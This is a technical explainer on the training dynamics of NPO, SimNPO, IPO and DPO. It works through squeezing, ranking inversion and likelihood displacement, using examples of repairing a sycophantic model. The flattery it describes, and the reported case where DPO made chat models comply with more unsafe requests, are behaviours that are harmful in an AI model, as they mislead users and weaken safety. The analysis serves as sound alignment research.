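NPO reduces the gradient weight on a bad response only as that response becomes less probable. DPO also reduces it when the preferred response becomes more probable, because this widens the margin between the two.

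The smaller $\beta$ is, the longer NPO behaves like gradient ascent. For small $\beta$, the loss on one response is approximately

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta\Delta}) \approx \frac{2}{\beta}\log 2 + \Delta + \frac{\beta\Delta^2}{4}$$

The first term does not depend on the model, so it does not affect the gradient. The last term, which slows the update, vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. The remaining term, $\Delta$, differs from the gradient-ascent loss only by the constant reference log-probability. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gradients of NPO and gradient ascent are equal in this limit.

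The weight falls to one half when $\log r$ is about $-1.1/\beta$, or −11 at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Since $\log r$ is a sum over tokens, a longer response reaches this point with a smaller drop in each token's probability. The drop per token is about 10% in a response of 100 tokens and about 89% in a response of five.

### How NPO differs from unlikelihood

The unlikelihood and NPO losses both have a lower limit of zero, and both push less as the bad text becomes less probable. Unlikelihood's weight depends on a token's current probability, while NPO's depends on how far the probability of the whole response has fallen relative to the reference model.

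Unlikelihood has to work token by token because long responses have very low probabilities. Applied to a whole response, the formula would give a weight equal to the response's probability divided by one minus that probability. Before training begins, this is 0.0025 for the agreeing response in the Sydney example, which has a log-probability of −6, and practically zero for a response with a log-probability of −154. NPO divides by the reference probability, so every response starts with a weight of 1, however long or improbable it is.

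They also distribute the push differently within a response. NPO gives every token the same weight $w$, so the push on each token's logit is $w(1-p)$. At the start this is 0.7 for "Sydney" and 0.01 for "the", so predictable words get the weakest push instead of the strongest.

### How fast the model moves away

Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO's shrinking weight greatly slows the model's divergence, but only for a simple case. They consider a logistic classifier with two labels, trained by plain gradient descent on the forget set alone. The proof makes these assumptions:

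- There are no more forget examples than input dimensions, and the inputs are linearly independent.
- The inputs are nearly orthogonal, so a step on one example hardly affects the others.
- The inputs and the starting weights are of limited size.
- For the NPO result, the step size is at most 1.

With gradient ascent, the change in the classifier's logits on the forget examples grows in proportion to the number of steps, while with NPO it grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. The change under NPO still has no upper limit, but it takes exponentially more steps to reach the same size.

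To illustrate the difference with a simpler calculation, suppose a gradient-ascent step always lowers the bad response's log-probability by 1, and an NPO step with $\beta = 0.1$ lowers it by the weight $w$.

| Total fall in log-probability | Steps with gradient ascent | Steps with NPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | about 14 |
| 50 | 50 | about 760 |
| 100 | 100 | about 110,000 |

The theorem does not carry over directly to language models. It assumes near-orthogonal inputs, but in a language model a step on one prompt often affects others. Training also usually uses Adam or a variant, which rescales the steps and, over a long run, would partly cancel a decline in weight shared by all the examples.

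The theorem also doesn't cover performance outside the forget set. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small artificial classification problem with 200 forget examples and 1,000 retain examples. Both gradient ascent and NPO came close to a retrained model on the forget examples within 1,200 steps. On the retain examples, gradient ascent then kept drifting away from the retrained model, even with an added loss to preserve performance on those examples. NPO with the same added loss drifted slowly and levelled off.

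### SimNPO: removing the reference model

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that NPO's reliance on the reference model causes a problem it calls reference model bias. NPO weights each response by how far its probability has fallen relative to the reference model, not by how probable it still is. Three of the four people who developed NPO also worked on this paper.

Suppose a model has memorised one 20-token response, which starts at a log-probability of −2, and has barely learned another of the same length, which starts at −60. After training lowers both log-probabilities by 10, NPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 gives both responses a weight of 0.54, even though the memorised one, now at −12, is still far more probable than the other, at −70. Fan and colleagues also object that every response starts with a weight near 1, so early NPO training does little to prevent the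 damage that gradient ascent causes.

Deleting the reference probability from NPO's weight would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. SimNPO instead replaces $\Delta(y)$ with the current log-probability divided by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \gamma\Big)\right]$$

The constant $\gamma$ makes the penalty stricter, but Fan and colleagues normally set it to zero because larger values harmed general performance. The weight on the gradient is then

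$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^\beta}{1 + q^\beta}, \qquad q = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $q$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. With a $\beta$ of 1, the memorised response in the example gets 12 times the weight of the other one. SimNPO resembles unlikelihood in this respect, since both weights depend on how probable the bad text is now.

To test the argument about memorisation, Fan and colleagues trained a model on one half of a TOFU forget set, then applied either NPO or SimNPO to both halves. A statistical test could still distinguish the NPO model from a retrained one on the memorised half, but could not distinguish the SimNPO model from a retrained one on either half.

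The argument about length is less general. Fan and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on artificial sequences and found that NPO hurt performance on the retained data more than SimNPO did when the model had to forget short sequences. They explain this with a rough calculation in which NPO forgets long responses in fewer steps than short ones. That result holds only while $\beta$ times the number of tokens is small. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, their formula implies that halving the typical token probability takes ten times as many steps for a 100-token response as for a 10-token one, because the weight on the longer response shrinks much sooner.

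### Where the removed probability goes

Neither NPO nor SimNPO has a term that specifies what should replace the bad response. Lowering that response's probability must raise the probability of others, and a single gradient step on a softmax shows which ones.

Suppose there are only three possible responses to the Sydney prompt, each with its own logit, and the developer penalises response $y$ by gradient ascent. The gradient of $\log p_y$ is $1 - p_y$ for the logit of $y$ and $-p_j$ for the logit of any other response $j$. A step of size $\eta$ moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit by $\eta(1 - p_y)$ and raises each of the others by $\eta p_j$. The new probabilities are

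$$p_y' \propto p_y\, e^{-\eta(1 - p_y)}, \qquad p_j' \propto p_j\, e^{\eta p_j}$$

The more probable a response already is, the more its logit rises. The table gives the result of one step with $\eta = 1$ from two invented starting points.

| Response | Agreement common: before | After | Agreement already rare: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (penalised) | 60% | 43.8% | 1% | 0.2% |
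| Evasion | 30% | 44.1% | 69% | 77.1% |
| Correction | 10% | 12.0% | 30% | 22.7% |

When the agreement is common, the evasion gains 14 percentage points and the correction gains only 2. If the correction had started at 30% and the evasion at 10%, the correction would have gained the 14 points instead.

When the agreement is already rare, the correction loses 7 points, although nothing in the loss penalises it. Those points go to the evasion, along with the little the agreement had left. For a small step, an unpenalised response gains probability only if its own probability plus that of the penalised response exceeds the sum of all the squared probabilities. For the correction, the first total is 0.70 and the sum of squares is 0.46 in the first example, so it gains. In the second example they are 0.31 and 0.57, so it loses.

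Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this the squeezing effect. They use it to explain why the preferred response can lose probability when DPO runs for too long on pairs the model did not write. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) sets out the theory from the same starting point, one step of gradient ascent in a simplified model, and notes that such negative gradients also occur in unlearning and reinforcement learning.

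Later descriptions differ slightly on which response gains the probability that the penalised one loses. According to *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025), it is the output that was most probable before the update. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) specifies the most probable output other than the penalised one. The second version is safer to rely on when repairing a model, because the habit a developer penalises is often the model's most probable response.

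The losses also differ in the second half of the table. If the agreement had a probability of 1% under the reference model too, NPO's weight is 1, so it takes the full step. Treating each response as a single token, unlikelihood's weight is 0.01 and SimNPO's is 0.02 with a $\beta$ of 1, so these losses barely change the model. NPO's weighting therefore limits squeezing when a response has become rare during training, but not when it was rare from the start. This is a reason to collect the bad responses from the model itself instead of writing them by hand or taking them from another model.

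*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) gives a similar explanation for squeezing in DPO on models that handle images and text. It attributes squeezing to "easy negatives", rejected responses on which the loss is already small but the downward push is still too large. If so, the problem is the size of the push rather than preference training itself.

The three-response calculation ignores the fact that responses share weights. "That's correct, it's Sydney" might be the most probable alternative to "Yes, Sydney is the capital", in which case it would gain the most under the softmax calculation. But in a real model, a step against one wording of the agreement may also lower the others. The calculation alone doesn't show which effect is stronger.

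### From one step to a whole run

The most probable alternative could change during training. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NPO keeps pushing towards the same responses.

They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, for 70 steps on 200 TOFU forget examples, with $\beta$ set to 0.1 and no retain loss. They then asked the final model reworded versions of the forget questions and recorded its answers, which they call endpoints. For each checkpoint, saved every 10 steps, they calculated whether a small NPO step would make the endpoints more or less probable. To do this, they took the inner product of the gradients of the NPO loss and the prediction loss on the endpoints. A positive inner product means that the step makes the endpoints more probable.

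The scores were positive at every checkpoint for both models, so NPO has a fairly stable direction even though the developer never specifies one. Some of this follows from the design, because the steps must on balance lead to the run's endpoint. The consistency across checkpoints is more informative. Positive scores are also not automatic, since the same measurement gave scores slightly below zero for PPO, a reinforcement-learning method. But a positive score doesn't show that the final answers are good, because a run that ends in evasion or broken text could score just as well.

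Wang and colleagues warn against applying the one-step squeezing result to whole training runs when the loss also includes a preferred response. They measured the effects of the preferred and rejected halves of the DPO loss separately on Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B. With Pythia, on new prompts from the same source as the training data, the preferred half caused most of the change, and the rejected half had no clear effect on its direction. On prompts from a different dataset, the rejected half at first moved both models away from their eventual answers and only later towards them.

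That early opposition helped the final model. When Wang and colleagues removed the push on rejected responses early in training, the final model won fewer comparisons against its starting point. Removing the push on preferred responses late in training, when that push was working against the endpoints, also reduced the win rate. The two halves of the DPO loss seem to restrain each other.

NPO alone has no term for good examples to restrain it. Developers often add a retain loss, which also influences the updates, so the direction that Wang and colleagues measured as steady without one may change during the run.

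## Predicting inversion or suppression before training

A developer can predict a good deal about a repair before training starts. For IPO, they need the reference model's log-probabilities for both responses in each pair. For NPO, they need a sample of what the model writes when it doesn't show the habit.

### When IPO reverses the order of a pair

The IPO loss on a pair is zero when the margin equals $1/(2\tau)$. Grouping the terms of the margin by model instead of by response gives

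$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Let $b = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ be the reference model's bias towards the dispreferred response. At zero loss, the trained model then has

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)} = \frac{1}{2\tau} - b$$

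The preferred response ends up more likely than the rejected one only if $1/(2\tau)$ is larger than $b$. In the Sydney example, $b$ is 6, so $\tau$ would have to be below 0.083 to reverse the order.

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, prove this condition and add a threshold for the loss. If the target $1/(2\tau)$ exceeds the bias $b$, the preferred response is at least as likely as the rejected one once the pair's loss has fallen to $(1/(2\tau) - b)^2$. With a target of 8 and a bias of 6, the loss starts at 64 and the threshold is 4. If the target is smaller than the bias, the rejected response is still more likely when the loss reaches zero.

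The corresponding threshold for DPO is $-\log\sigma(\beta b)$, which is 0.44 for a bias of 6 and a $\beta$ of 0.1. DPO has no finite target when one response always wins, so in principle it can reverse any pair. When raters disagree, its best margin is finite and the bias can exceed it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, derive the same kind of condition for RLHF, whose best policy favours the preferred response only if $b$ is less than the difference in reward divided by $\beta$. They call the set of policies that have improved on the reference model but still favour the wrong response the "undesirable solution space". If IPO's target is smaller than the bias, the policy that minimises its loss is in that space.

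DPO also slows down before the order of the two responses has changed. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this premature satisfaction. In its example, the dispreferred response leads by 3 in the reference model and still leads by 1 in the current model. With a $\beta$ of 1, the weight on DPO's gradient has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12. IPO with a target of 2 would stop at that point.

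### How large the bias is in real models

Chen and colleagues calculated $b$ for pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments on chatbot replies, using the small language model Pythia-2.8B. Three pairs they chose as hard to learn had biases of 457.6, 423.4 and 418.7. Three they chose as easy to reverse had biases between 0.26 and 0.45. An IPO target of 5 would be more than enough for the easy pairs but far too small for the hard ones, which would need a $\tau$ of about 0.001.

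These values are extremes, and much of the difference comes from length. In the pair with a bias of 457.6, the preferred response is a long paragraph of advice about VPN services and the dispreferred one is "You're welcome." Almost any model would give the short reply a higher probability. Repair datasets can have the same problem when the corrections include explanations. Keeping the two responses in each pair similar in length makes $b$ smaller and easier to interpret.

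Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the other. They tested four preference-trained models on a dataset with several human ratings per pair.

| Model | Ranking accuracy | Accuracy per token | Median ideal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 54% | 99% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 53% | 99% |
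| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 53% | 99% |

The ideal accuracy is the accuracy that perfect optimisation of the RLHF or DPO objective would give on these pairs, and the table shows its median over five values of $\beta$. Some of the gap again comes from length, since accuracy rises above 50% when the log-probabilities are averaged per token. The developers also may not have trained on these pairs, so the table is weak evidence about pairs that a model is trained on directly.

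Chen and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence on that point. They trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, with three random seeds each, and followed a sample of 1,000 training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ordered pairs by the time the loss on held-out data was lowest. The loss had fallen mainly because the margin grew on pairs already in the right order.

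Newer results are consistent with this. Yuan and colleagues measured the bias of three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs. Even the version already trained with SimPO, a preference loss that needs no reference model, favoured the wrong response in about 45% of pairs. In a separate run, they trained a supervised fine-tuned version with DPO, after which it ordered 55.9% of held-out pairs correctly. The results in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) are more encouraging, since every ranking loss tested brought the model's ordering of responses closer to the target order than it was before training. But the average correlation can improve even if most of the wrongly ordered pairs don't reverse.

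None of these figures measures how often IPO reverses a pair. Chen and colleagues ran some early IPO experiments but did not report the results, so their claim about IPO is based on algebra.

### Choosing a target from the bias

A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, calculate $b$ for every pair and choose $\tau$ so that the target exceeds most of these values. If the software averages log-probabilities over tokens, $b$ must also be an average, and the condition then applies to the order of the two responses by average log-probability per token.

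Setting the target high enough for the worst pair is usually a mistake, because IPO uses the same target for every pair. A target of 458 would reverse the VPN pair at zero loss, but it would also push the margin towards 458 on pairs where 0.5 was enough. Chen and colleagues found that moving far from the reference model in DPO training lowered the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge model preferred the trained model's answers. Ranking accuracy and the win rate rose together early on, but later the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising.

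A uniform target also affects pairs that need no repair. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) proves under mild assumptions that a loss in this family cannot improve the policy on prompts where the reference model does poorly without making it worse on prompts where the model's probabilities already match the proportions of human preferences. Making the model more certain about the capital of Australia does no harm, but making it more certain on a question where reasonable people disagree could be an overcorrection.

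Chen and colleagues suggest a separate target for each pair, based on its bias. Yuan and colleagues make a similar change to DPO, treating the reference model as neutral wherever it favours the wrong response. With this change, the share of held-out pairs in the right order rose from 55.9% to 60.4%, whereas adding the ordinary prediction loss on preferred responses raised it only to 56.3%. The same change would give IPO a target of $1/(2\tau)$ plus the bias whenever the bias is positive, so zero loss would always mean the right order. Yuan and colleagues did not test that version. They warn that their method can amplify labelling errors, because the reference model can also appear to favour the wrong response when a pair's labels are swapped.

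*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) instead adds a penalty to DPO. The penalty applies to the reply the reference model gives when it picks the most probable token at each step, but only while the trained model still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. In a repair, that reply will often be the habit itself, so the penalty would suppress the habit only until the pair inverted.

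### One example under both losses

Suppose the sycophantic model responds to a false claim with flattery 90% of the time, an honest correction 9% of the time and something off-topic 1% of the time. For simplicity, we treat each kind of answer as a single response. The bias towards flattery over correction is $\ln(0.90/0.09) = 2.3$.

With a $\tau$ of 0.5, IPO's target is 1. At zero loss, the ratio of honesty to flattery has grown from 0.1 to $0.1 \times e^1 = 0.27$, so flattery is still almost four times as probable. With a $\tau$ of 0.1, the target is 5 and the ratio becomes $0.1 \times e^5 = 14.8$, so honesty is about 15 times as probable. Honesty becomes more probable than flattery when $\tau$ is below about 0.22.

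The loss still does not determine the share of off-topic responses. The model responds honestly about 93% of the time if that share stays at 1%, but only 9.4% of the time if it rises to 90%. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) gives a similar counterexample for DPO. The reference model produces only two responses, but during training the model starts producing a third that is much worse than either, even though the DPO objective improves.

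The result can be predicted more precisely if each response has its own logit. The IPO loss depends on the difference between the honest and flattering logits, so each gradient step raises one, lowers the other by the same amount and leaves the off-topic logit unchanged. To reach a margin of 5, the two logits move by 2.5 each, and the off-topic share ends at 0.8%.

For NPO, suppose training cuts flattery to 1% and the other responses share the freed probability in proportion to their earlier probabilities. If honest answers were nine times as probable as off-topic ones, they end at 89.1% and off-topic answers at 9.9%. Proportional sharing is exact if only the flattering logit changes. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof, where raising one option's logit changes the probabilities of all the others by a common factor. Real gradient steps give the more probable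 alternative an even larger share because of the squeezing effect.

Now swap the starting shares of the honest and off-topic answers. The same penalty gives off-topic answers 89.1% and honesty 9.9%.

| Starting shares and training | Flattery | Honest | Off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest 9%, off-topic 1%** | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.5$ | 77.5% | 21.1% | 1.4% |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 6.3% | 92.9% | 0.8% |
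| NPO, flattery cut to 1% | 1.0% | 89.1% | 9.9% |
| **Honest 1%, off-topic 9%** | 90.0% | 1.0% | 9.0% |
| IPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 25.9% | 42.6% | 31.5% |
| NPO, flattery cut to 1% | 1.0% | 9.9% | 89.1% |

The IPO rows assume separate logits and zero loss, and the NPO rows assume proportional sharing. After the swap, the bias towards flattery is 4.5, just below IPO's target of 5. Honesty still becomes the most common answer, but it makes up less than half of all answers.

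### Two possible answers or many

If a model can only answer "yes" or "no", any probability that one answer loses must go to the other. A penalty that pushes "yes" below 50% therefore makes "no" the more probable answer. Starting from 90%, the log-probability of "yes" has to fall by only 0.59 to reach 50%. NPO has no target that would stop the fall before that point, although a weak or brief run might not reach it.

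Most conversations allow many answers, so a pair can invert without the honest answer becoming the model's usual one. In the last row of the table, the honest answer is almost ten times as probable as the flattering one, which counts as inversion by the definition used here, but the user gets an off-topic answer nine times out of ten. When answers are open-ended, a penalty makes the honest answer the usual one only if it was already the second most probable, after the habitual answer.

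A forced-choice test would miss this problem because it reduces an open-ended question to two answers. It would compare only the probabilities of the honest and flattering answers, at 91% and 9%, and the repair would look successful. The same can happen with any benchmark that scores the letters A and B without letting the model write freely.

When training suppresses an answer, the model's next most likely answer is sometimes a good one. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) applies the unlikelihood loss to wrong solutions in which a model is highly confident, to try to move probability to solutions that might be correct. This makes sense if the model already gives correct solutions a reasonable probability, but the penalty does not teach the model any correct solutions.

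Before using a punitive loss, a developer can check this by sampling answers to the repair prompts and discarding those that show the habit. In the first version of the example, 1,000 samples would leave about 100 answers, about 90 of them honest. In the second, about 90 would be off-topic, so the developer would know that a penalty alone was likely to give a bad result.

### "IPO inverts, NPO suppresses"

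IPO does not always invert a learned behaviour, and NPO does not always merely suppress it. With a $\tau$ of 0.5, IPO makes flattery rarer without making honesty more likely than flattery, while NPO makes honesty the usual answer when it was already the second most likely.

An IPO pair contains both the habitual response and a preferred one, so the developer can calculate the target needed to make the preferred response more likely than the habitual one. An NPO example contains only the habitual response, and what replaces it depends on the model's other answers. Whether NPO inverts the habit is therefore determined by the model and the prompt as much as by the loss.

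NPO also doesn't stop when the order of the behaviours changes. In the first version of the example, honesty becomes more likely than flattery once flattery falls below 47%. When flattery has fallen to 1%, NPO with a $\beta$ of 0.1 still pushes it down with 78% of the initial weight.

### What the calculation ignores

**Early stopping.** The IPO condition applies when the loss reaches zero, and real runs usually end before that. Hu and colleagues point out that early stopping, weight decay and limits on model size all restrict which policies training can reach, so the theoretical optimum may be a poor guide to the actual result. Early stopping is most likely to prevent inversion in pairs whose bias is just below the target. With a target of 5, a pair with a bias of 2.3 changes order when training reaches 46% of the target margin, but a pair with a bias of 4.5 changes only at 90%. A target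 slightly above the bias is therefore too low for a run that might stop early.

**Shared parameters.** In the example, training can change each response's logit independently. In a real model, the responses depend on shared weights, so the shares in the table are illustrations rather than forecasts. Shared weights can also help a repair when all the pairs train the same behaviour.

Flattery and honesty can each be worded in many ways. Suppose the 90% of answers that flatter are split evenly among ten sentences, and the 9% that are honest are split evenly among a thousand. Each flattering sentence then has a probability of 9%, and each honest one 0.009%. The bias between a flattering sentence and an honest one is 6.9, although the bias between the two kinds of answer is 2.3. A flattering sentence can therefore remain more likely than the honest one it is paired with, even when honest answers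 have become more common overall.

**Unseen prompts.** The developer knows $b$ only for prompts in the dataset, and the theory of Chen and colleagues covers only the training pairs. On a new prompt, the bias may be larger and the margin carried over from training may be smaller. If a run reaches a margin of 5 on its training pairs but only 2 on new prompts, the example with a bias of 2.3 inverts in training but stays sycophantic in use. The developer could detect this by calculating $b$ on a separate set of prompts before training and the margin on the same set afterwards.

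## Reading the training curves: when the preferred response also loses probability

The IPO and DPO losses depend only on the difference between the two responses' log-ratios, so both responses can lose probability while the margin grows, as *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers for DPO's tendency to drive both probabilities towards zero. A developer who watches only the loss, the margin or `rewards/accuracies` will not notice that both probabilities are falling.

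### What to plot

A developer needs separate curves for the preferred responses, the dispreferred responses, and the answers the model itself generates. At each checkpoint, the model answers a fixed set of prompts, and the developer records each answer's type and log-probability per token. If both responses in the pairs become less probable while the model's own answers become more probable, probability is concentrating on text outside the pairs, and the developer has to read that text to tell whether this is a problem.

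The whole curve matters, not just its last point. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO training on a model that handles images and text. The preferred response's probability rose at first, which would have made an early checkpoint look healthy, then declined markedly after step 1,000, while the dispreferred response's probability also fell.

### Displacement with one prompt and one token

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) coined the term "likelihood displacement" in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those responses are much worse.

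Earlier work had attributed the preferred response's loss of probability to limited model size, long responses or interference between training examples. Razin and colleagues removed the last two factors by training on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses. In each prompt, they asked the model whether it would say a given statement. They first fine-tuned three models on suitable one-word answers, then ran 100 steps of DPO or IPO, with up to ten prompts per setting. They kept only runs in which the loss fell at every step, so unstable training does not explain the results.

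| Model | Preferred / dispreferred | Fall in preferred token, DPO | Fall in preferred token, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes / No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.88 to 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.07 to 0.06 |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.62 to 0.59 |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.99 to 0.95 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.91 to 0.66 |

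IPO also lowers the preferred response's probability, but by less than DPO in five of the six settings. This doesn't establish that IPO is safer, because its learning rate was ten times lower than DPO's. Razin and colleagues also set IPO's $\tau$ to 0.01, which puts the target at 50. With a larger $\tau$, the log-probabilities barely changed, so these runs do not test IPO near a modest target.

The probability mostly went to harmless variants, such as lowercase "yes", when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but some of it went to the opposite answer when they had similar meanings. After five DPO steps that trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by about 0.40.

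The numbers in the table are the largest falls between any two steps, and many of them were temporary. By step 25, most of OLMo's probability had moved from "Yes" to "no" with a space in front. By step 100, Gemma-2B had returned to "No" and Llama-3-8B to "Sure". With IPO, OLMo moved through "Yes" more slowly. The probability of "Yes" was up by 0.50 at step 25, and "no" had replaced it by step 100. A run that stops early could therefore end when the fall is largest.

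### Why similar responses cause it

Before choosing each token, a language model turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) $h$, called the hidden embedding. Every possible token $z$ has its own vector $W_z$, called its unembedding. The token's logit is the inner product of $h$ and $W_z$, which is large when the two vectors point the same way.

For a pair of single tokens, DPO and IPO both push $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. This changes the logit of every token, including those outside the pair. Suppose a single number represents each token on a scale from denial to agreement, with "Yes" at +1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the direction is $-1 - (-2) = +1$, which points towards "Yes".

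| Token | Number | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −1 | 85% | −1 | 53% |
| Never (dispreferred) | −2 | 5% | −2 | 1% |
| Yes | +1 | 10% | +1 | 46% |

The margin has grown by 1, as intended, but "No" has lost 32 percentage points and "Yes" has gained 36. Razin and colleagues prove a general version for training on one pair. The preferred token's log-probability falls faster the larger this sum is:

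$$\langle W_{y_w}, W_{y_l}\rangle + \sum_{z \neq y_w, y_l} \pi_\theta(z \mid x)\,\langle W_z,\; W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The first term is large when the two tokens are similar. The second is large when the model already gives probability to other tokens that lie in the direction of the push. Their theory treats hidden embeddings as numbers that training can adjust freely. They also prove that if training left $h$ fixed and changed only the unembeddings, the preferred token could not lose probability, so the effect requires $h$ to move.

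### The CHES score

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings before every token matter. Razin and colleagues summarise them in the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES}_x(y_w, y_l) = \langle H_w, H_l \rangle - \lVert H_w \rVert^2, \qquad H_w = \sum_{k=1}^{|y_w|} h_{x,\,y_{w,<k}}$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings the model produces just before each token of the preferred response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the dispreferred response. A higher score predicts more displacement. If $H_w$ is (3, 1) and $H_l$ is (2, 2), the score is $8 - 10 = -2$. If the dispreferred response is twice as long and $H_l$ becomes (4, 4), the score rises to $16 - 10 = 6$.

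The score simplifies the theory by setting every coefficient to one. In the theory, each product of embeddings has its own coefficient between −2 and 2, and Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive.

The score was tested on 512 UltraFeedback pairs from each of five points in the ranking, from lowest to highest, with a separate DPO run for each group. In all three models, the groups with higher scores showed more displacement, while in the groups with low scores the preferred responses gained probability. Neither the edit distance between the two responses nor the similarity of their last hidden embeddings predicted displacement. IPO runs on another dataset gave the same ranking. The comparison between groups is the strongest evidence for the score because every group had the same size and training settings.

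Length also affects the score. In the example above, pairs with high scores often had a longer dispreferred response. In a repair, a long correction paired with a short agreement tends to have a low score, which is good, but also a large bias $b$, which makes inversion harder. The score takes one pass over the data to compute, so a developer can check both the score and $b$ before training.

### The refusal experiment

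Razin and colleagues next tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. For each of several hundred prompts, the model generated two responses. A refusal ranked above a non-refusal, and a reward model ranked two responses of the same kind. More than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals.

DPO training aimed solely at refusal made the models more compliant. Refusals on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on test prompts. IPO had the same effect. Training only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, also lowered refusal rates.

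They then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, and refusal rates now rose during DPO training. Adding the ordinary prediction loss on preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised refusals less. A third remedy used "gold" pairs from other models, each with one refusal and one non-refusal. The table gives the change in the preferred responses' log-probability.

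| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| Original pairs plus prediction loss | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |
| Gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |

Filtering raised refusals even though the preferred refusals still lost a great deal of probability, so other refusals must have gained enough to compensate. The prediction loss made the preferred wording much more likely but raised refusals less than filtering did. The curve for the preferred response is therefore a poor measure of how often the model refuses.

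Part of the benefit of filtering may have come from training less. The filtered set held only about 18 pairs, which at the stated settings (one pass over the data and a batch size of 32) means about one update instead of twelve. The gold runs used a full set of pairs, but their learning rate was five times lower.

The experiment suggests that, for a repair, pairing a correction with an agreement is safer than pairing two corrections that differ only in quality. The first kind of pair resembles a gold pair, while the second resembles the pairs of refusals that caused the damage.

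Developers who add a prediction loss to IPO also need to set its weight separately from the one they use with DPO. Razin and colleagues used a weight of 1,000 with IPO, against 0.1 or 1 with DPO, because the IPO loss is much larger. At their settings, the initial gradient coefficient on each response is 100 for IPO and 0.05 for DPO.

### When both curves move the right way

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, derive a condition for the preferred response to hold or gain probability while the dispreferred one loses it. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's weights. Let $d_w$ be the loss's upward push on the preferred response and $d_l$ its downward push on the dispreferred one. In a very small training step on one pair, the log-probabilities change at the rates

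$$\dot z_w = d_w \lVert s_w\rVert^2 - d_l \langle s_w, s_l\rangle, \qquad \dot z_l = d_w \langle s_w, s_l\rangle - d_l \lVert s_l\rVert^2$$

The inner product $\langle s_w, s_l \rangle$ measures how much the two responses share. When it is positive, as it usually was in their experiments, pushing one response down also pulls the other down. With $\rho$ as the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and both pushes positive, the curves move the right way if

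$$\rho\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert} \;\le\; \frac{d_w}{d_l} \;\le\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\frac{\lVert s_l\rVert}{\lVert s_w\rVert}$$

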